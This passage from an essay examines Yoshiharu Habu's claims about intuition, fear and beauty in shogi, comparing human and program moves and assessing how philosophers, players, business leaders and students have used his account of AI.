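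The new complaint doesn't hold for all programs either. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, found a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in them. He thought conventional engines, by contrast, could drift when a position had no solution to calculate. Sadler was talking about chess and Habu mostly about the shogi programs he used, but a program that decides afresh at every move can look purposeful if its judgments are stable enough.

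Habu was more concrete about fear in 2022. He said players dislike being in check or having enemy pieces close in, so a game can feel much closer to them even when the program gives them an 80% chance of winning. Fujii added that this figure measures how easily the program would win from that position, which may differ from how easily a person would.

### Comparing the moves themselves

If people avoid what looks dangerous and programs do not, the two should choose different moves even when they are equally strong. Fujita and Takeuchi (2024) compared human and program play in *将棋における特徴や平均悪手にみられるAIと人間の差* ("Differences between AI and humans in features and average bad moves in shogi"). They wanted to find out what makes programs' play look unnatural, so that developers could build opponents people enjoy playing.

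They took human games from two published collections and program games from a server where programs played each other in 2017. They kept only players with similar ratings, at the level of strong amateurs. From the 20th move on, they counted how often certain kinds of move occurred. They then used a much stronger program to measure how many evaluation points each move lost on average.

| Measure | People | Programs |
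|---|---|---|
| Average loss per move, opening | 30.9 | 32.8 |
| Average loss per move, middlegame | 71.1 | 61.3 |
| Average loss per move, endgame | 126.7 | 103.0 |
| Average loss, advancing moves | 53.2 | 45.9 |
| Average loss, retreating moves | 78.9 | 58.5 |
| Retreats as share of all moves | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| Captures as share of opening moves | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| Opening moves that bring own king and enemy rook closer together | 7.6% | 10.1% |

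The last two rows partly support Habu. Programs started fights sooner and more often let their king and the enemy rook come closer together. The retreats fit less well, because people retreated about as often as programs did, and frightened players should retreat more than fearless ones. People's retreats were worse, though, giving away 35% more than programs' retreats, compared with 16% more for advances. Fujita and Takeuchi suggest that people find it hard to decide to retreat because shogi is mostly about moving forward. If so, the blind spot comes from a habit of attacking and has little to do with survival.

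These averages have no margins of error, and some of the differences are small. The program games date from 2012, the year of Habu's book, so they show how programs played then and not how they play now. Counts of the moves played also can't show which other moves a player or program considered.

### Losing one's bearings

Habu's most recent statement, an interview published in April 2026 as *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"; Habu, 2026), is about the players. He said that almost every professional now uses artificial intelligence to prepare. When an opponent plays something the preparation did not cover, he said, even experienced professionals feel thrown into an unknown position and have become more prone to mistakes.

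Habu compares the older way of preparing to climbing a mountain one step at a time. He likens a player who has left the thinking to a program to someone dropped by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb on from there. Without the program, which had been his compass, the player doesn't know where he is or which way to go. Habu advises players to learn why a move is good and the steps that lead to it, as well as the move itself.

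He doesn't use the word intuition in this essay, but the argument can easily be connected with *直感力*. A player who has memorised a program's recommendations knows the moves but hasn't built up the experience behind them. Nobody can see that gap while the game follows his preparation, but once the game departs from it, his intuition has little to draw on.

Habu gives no figures, and there is another possible explanation. Opponents also prepare with programs and can look for surprises that are hard to answer, so players might make more mistakes after leaving their preparation even if their intuition were as good as ever. One could check by comparing the average loss over the first ten moves after a game leaves known positions, in games from before and after players took up these programs, using only positions of similar difficulty.

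Habu says that someone who brings their own questions to the programs may learn in half a year what used to take five years. But he also recommends deliberately spending time where the compass does not work, for example by facing unfamiliar positions without a program, or by arguing about a question with other people and getting it wrong along the way.

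## How commentators have used Habu's account

Hardly any writers on artificial intelligence seem to cite *直感力* itself. Shibata quotes it, but to argue that business people should put their hunches into words. Writers who want Habu's views on machines turn to his 2017 book, his 2018 conversations with Yamanaka, or his interviews and panel discussions. This is sensible, since the 2012 book is about how people decide, and even PHP's summary of the 2020 edition doesn't mention computers. As a result, most of what circulates as Habu's view of intuition and AI dates from 2017 or later, at least five years after *直感力* was published.

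### Ino on fear and reverence

Ino, a specialist in applied ethics and German philosophy at Mie University, cites only the 2017 book and admits knowing little more about shogi than how the pieces move. Ino holds that machines have overtaken people wherever success depends on quantity, such as the speed and accuracy of calculation. Ino looks for a qualitative difference between people and machines in the sense of beauty and in fear.

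Ino deals with intuition in a few lines, granting that machines can do some of what Habu calls subtraction but saying anyone can guess that intuition is where people are strong. Ino offers no evidence and doesn't discuss policy networks, which narrow the moves before any search. *Research into Using Reinforcement Learning to Reproduce Human Intuition* describes a network that picked moves in checkmate problems without searching. It found the right move about 60% of the time in positions from randomly played games, but on properly composed problems it did worse than choosing a check at random. This failure may not support Ino's view, because the network had trained on positions that no sensible player would reach, and the result may reflect that poor experience more than any limit on machines.

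The main argument runs as follows:

1. People narrow their moves with a sense of beauty, which programs seem to lack because they feel no fear (Habu).
2. Mere fear differs from reverence, which involves reason (Kant).
3. Only a being with autonomy, meaning a will that gives itself its own law, can feel reverence.
4. A machine cannot have autonomy, even in principle.
5. Any fear in a machine would therefore be simulated or provisional, and far from human reverence.

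Ino connects beauty with fear through a history that Habu only hints at. In this history, players feared dangerous choices and kept rejecting them, their habits hardened into standard openings, and a sense of beauty grew out of this process. That may explain why players like familiar shapes, but people also admire dangerous play. A Chinese student's essay on the Yamanaka conversations, *棋盘上的未来之歌* ("A song of the future on the board"), gives the "Immortal Game" of 1851 as an example of beauty. In that game, the chess master Adolf Anderssen sacrificed his queen and both rooks to force mate, moves that a player guided by fear would have rejected.

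The distinction between fear and reverence comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant writes that when people judge overwhelming nature to be a power that has no hold over them, they recognise that they are physically weak but find in their own reason a standard beside which everything in nature is small. Similarly, he writes that a virtuous person fears God without being afraid of him. He uses the same German verb for both kinds of fear, but only the first involves understanding one's own limits.

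Habu was writing about an instinct for survival, which doesn't require reverence. Even if a machine could never feel reverence, it might still avoid danger. A programmer could penalise every line in which one slip loses the game, and the program would then play timidly regardless of what it felt. Kant's and Habu's ideas of beauty don't match well either. Kant held that people judge a thing beautiful without any interest in its use, whereas Habu's player prefers well-shaped moves because they tend to win.

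Ino's argument depends most on the claim that machine autonomy is impossible in principle, but it supports that claim the least. Ino says many experts doubt that AI could have autonomy, which is a reason to think it unlikely but doesn't show that it is impossible. Ino also points out that it would be unprecedented in the history of life for a mind to give itself an autonomy it never had. But the first living cell was also unprecedented, so a lack of precedent doesn't show that something is impossible.

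The information scholar Toru Nishigaki, on whose work Ino relies, makes a more serious argument. Living things produce and maintain themselves, while people build machines to serve outside purposes. This difference is real, but Ino would still have to show that only something that builds its own body can give itself a law. Kant's view doesn't support that step, because he ties autonomy to being rational, not to being alive. He also held that causes fully determine human actions when we view them as events in nature, and that we cannot observe freedom. A Kantian therefore can't prove that a machine lacks autonomy by pointing to its code. This is no reason to think shogi programs are autonomous, and Ino could have made the weaker claim that nothing suggests they are.

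Ino isn't consistent about the stronger claim. Ino rules out machine autonomy in principle, but in the same sentence calls it a dream "at the present stage", and ends the paper by wondering whether a time when AI feels fear is approaching. In a footnote, Ino accepts that engineers may well give AI autonomy for work in space, polar regions or the deep sea. Autonomy in the footnote presumably means acting without an operator, which is much less than Kant's autonomy.

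Ino confuses the two meanings of autonomy when discussing danger. Ino argues that because AI has no autonomy, its designers and operators are responsible for what it does, and fears that it will run out of control and threaten civilisation are groundless. Holding the designers responsible is reasonable, but it doesn't make the machine safe. A deep-sea robot with only the kind of autonomy described in the footnote can still go badly wrong.

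Ino is more convincing on why people fear AI, and that argument doesn't depend on Kant. People aren't afraid of pocket calculators or power shovels, although both easily outdo us. But AI is largely out of sight, and people often can't follow the grounds for its judgments.

### Players on software without fear

Players were talking about fearless programs well before Habu's 2017 book. Akinori Kubo, a researcher at Hitotsubashi University, discusses the Den'osen matches between professionals and programs in *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting analogies"), a 2016 essay for the magazine *Field+*. The programs won ten games, lost five and drew one before the series ended in 2015. Kubo doesn't cite Habu.

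The players Kubo quotes include Koru Abe, who beat a program in 2013. Abe said that people are afraid to read lines that look bad for them, so they look for a safer way, while a computer reads those lines properly and goes ahead. He also said that a computer doesn't tire or give up, and he thought human players needed these qualities too.

Tetsuro Itodani, then holder of the Ryuo title, suggested that professionals waste moves when they play the *anaguma* ("bear in the hole") formation against programs. In this formation, a player tucks the king into a corner behind gold and silver generals. This takes many moves but makes it hard for the opponent to give check. Between professionals, the player with the safer king can attack without worrying much and makes fewer mistakes than the opponent. A program doesn't worry about its king, so the extra moves don't give the professional this advantage.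 In 2014 the program Yaneuraou beat Shinya Sato's *anaguma* with a thinner formation that professionals considered so inferior against the *anaguma* that they hardly ever played it.

One game can't show that fear was the reason. A king in the corner also leaves fewer checks to calculate, which would help a calm but overworked player. Researchers could compare how often *anaguma* wins in games between people and in games between programs. If it won more often between people, they could check whether the difference shrank when players had more time to think. A much smaller difference would suggest that much of the advantage came from having less to calculate.

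For Kubo, part of a professional's strength is noticing early signs of trouble and controlling the dread of losing while finding a way forward, so Kubo doesn't conclude that players should simply get rid of fear. Kubo also expects players who try to copy the programs' persistence to end up with a style that differs from both the programs' and their old one.

Kubo argues more broadly that people change the measures by which they compare themselves with machines. In early twentieth-century America, people called vending machines and aircraft autopilots robots or "mechanical men", and nobody sees much likeness now. If intelligence means adding and subtracting, pocket calculators surpassed us long ago. Calling software fearless likewise describes it by what a human player would feel in its place. This can help find weaknesses in human play, as Itodani's idea shows, but it doesn't explain how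 a program chooses its moves. Some measures, such as game results, don't depend on how one defines intelligence, and the programs won ten of the sixteen games.

### Habu among business leaders

In July 2017 Keidanren brought Habu together with the cognitive scientist Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the government's council on AI strategy, and Kenichiro Yamanishi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. In the discussion, published that October, the other participants respond to Habu's remarks there rather than to any of his books.

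Habu explained that getting better at shogi means getting better at telling good shapes from bad ones at a glance. Programs show players moves they would never have considered, which widens the range of what players can accept as beautiful. Programs play one another at about a game a second, and Habu said that these masses of games, which look meaningless to people, include openings that were standard 50 or 100 years ago and have turned out to be better than their reputation.

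Yamanishi asked whether players understand why such a move is good before they play it. Habu thought they probably don't really understand. He said people couldn't find some of the moves in a hundred years.

This makes it harder to argue, as Habu did in 2012, that people can explain their intuitive choices. A player may adopt a move because a program rates it highly, see it often and come to like the look of it. The move will then come to mind as quickly as any other, even though the player never knew the reason for it. Habu's answer also complicates the argument of his 2017 book. If people can learn to find a program's moves beautiful, a program can produce beautiful moves without having a sense of beauty.

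Habu still thought programs lacked a certain kind of creativity. He said that a creative move may start with a score of −300 or −500, so a program drops it, though in real games such moves often turn out well ten or twenty moves later. But a program revises a move's score as it searches further, so it will miss the idea only if it stops too soon or misjudges the resulting position, which are limits of particular programs at a particular time. He also complained that programs show no consistent strategy, an objection he would connect with beauty in 2022.

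Anzai doubted that it makes sense to compare people with AI. A lion runs faster than a person, but nobody concludes that lions are superior. This is a good objection to asking whether people or AI are better overall, but we can still compare them at a single task, and Anzai accepted that AI can surpass people in particular respects. A missing human quality matters only if the task requires it, and programs had won at shogi without whatever Habu thought they lacked.

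Anzai's view of fear was closer to Kubo's than to Ino's. He said that a robot given a goal will keep working towards it, whereas a professional who becomes anxious will step back, however absorbed in the work. Anxiety helps to control behaviour. An engineer could try to build something with the same function, such as a rule that halts a task when warning signs accumulate, without settling whether the machine feels anything. Anzai thought AI would not have human emotions or social abilities for some time, but he repeatedly declined to say it never would. He took the same view of whether a shogi program might one day want to play shogi. His caution is easier to defend than Ino's certainty, because there is no proof either way.

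Habu had called deep learning a black box. Yamanishi applied this to management, arguing that executives can't rely on a system that explains its decisions poorly, because they must account for their own. Anzai added that people can explain their choices because they think in language, but Habu's remark about moves that players don't understand counts against that. Yamanishi's conclusion doesn't depend on Anzai's claim. A board of directors needs reasons it can check and someone who will answer for the decision, and it can ask for both whether the idea came from a person or a program.

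### Student readers in China

The student essay that mentions the Immortal Game draws on Habu and Yamanaka for the idea that intuition comes from experience and guides people towards beautiful moves. It applies this idea to science, using Yamanaka's search for the genes that return an adult cell to an early, flexible state. According to the essay, the key to finding the right four among 24 candidates was a feeling that certain genes looked suspicious.

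The example fits the choice of 24 candidate genes better than the work that followed. Yamanaka's laboratory narrowed the 24 to four largely by leaving out one gene at a time and seeing whether the method still worked. A hunch may have helped to produce the list, but systematic testing cut it down, much as a shogi player reads ahead to check a move that intuition suggests.

The essay also describes AI as working through every possibility, which can't be right for Go. Ino gives the number of legal Go positions as about 2.1 × 10^170, so AlphaGo had to be selective. The essay's hopeful conclusion, that people and AI can improve each other's play, doesn't depend on this mistake. Habu's remarks on widening taste support half of that conclusion.

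Wu starts from the same conversations but applies the phrase "black box" to people. Wu argues that nobody can see how human intelligence arises, so AI can only work backwards from its results and can't recover the process that produced them. That may be true, but a program doesn't need to follow the human process to play well. AlphaZero, for example, learned shogi without any human games.

### Schools, business and the press since 2025

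Habu addressed schools himself in his April 2026 essay, the opening message of a careers-guidance magazine. He warns about players who lose their compass, but says he doesn't mean that AI weakens people's thinking. He considers it a waste to use AI only to avoid tiresome work when it could help people develop their talents. He says he is still working out how to use it properly, and that age and experience give nobody a head start.

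Teachers should be careful with the shogi comparison. The rules forbid professionals from using a program during a game, but many pupils will go on to jobs where they can consult AI all day. AI may still answer some of their questions badly, and they would need enough knowledge of their own to notice. Practising without AI helps with this, but how much practice pupils need will depend on the work.

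Other players have made related points without drawing on Habu. Masataka Sugimoto, Sota Fujii's teacher, said in Mitsubishi Electric's *Choose better, not best* (2025) that young players use AI skilfully but that human experience and intuition are "being somewhat ignored". He said programs are displacing moves he had always believed in. Habu had said in 2017 that programs were bringing old openings back, and both claims can be true of different openings. Sugimoto also said that many professionals choose a move they believe in over the one a program calls best. He put this down partly to pride, but there is also a practical reason, since the program's move may be best only for someone who can find the difficult moves that have to follow it.

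Fujii takes a similar view of what people should cultivate. News On Japan's *What AI Cannot Replace* (1 December 2026) reports that he thinks intuition and independent thinking are becoming more important as AI surpasses people in calculation and analysis. His opinion deserves attention because he is the leading player of the AI era, but it can't show how much of his strength comes from intuition.

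Publishers still use this vocabulary. In its blurb for *AI時代の最善手* ("The best move in the age of AI"), a 2025 book by the Go champion Ryo Ichiriki, PHP promises reading by the power of intuition, planning by overall judgment and playing by decisiveness. All three Japanese nouns are titles of books by Habu, but they are also ordinary words among players, so the blurb is weak evidence of his influence. It also blurs his distinction between intuition and reading, since Habu holds that players use intuition to pick the moves they then read.

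Noboru Tamaru's 2026 column *「控室から悲鳴が！」“AI級の藤井聡太”ですら…なぜ“19手詰め”を見落とすのか？* also uses Habu as an example of intuition going wrong. Tamaru, a retired professional, asks how even Fujii could overlook a forced checkmate 19 moves long. He blames the false feeling that no mate exists, and illustrates its dangers with a game that Habu lost to a sudden mate. He draws on Habu's games, not his books. Fujii had used all his remaining time on the move that let the mate slip, so thinking longer doesn't always correct a mistaken first impression. A player who feels sure there is no mate will probably spend the time reading other lines of play.
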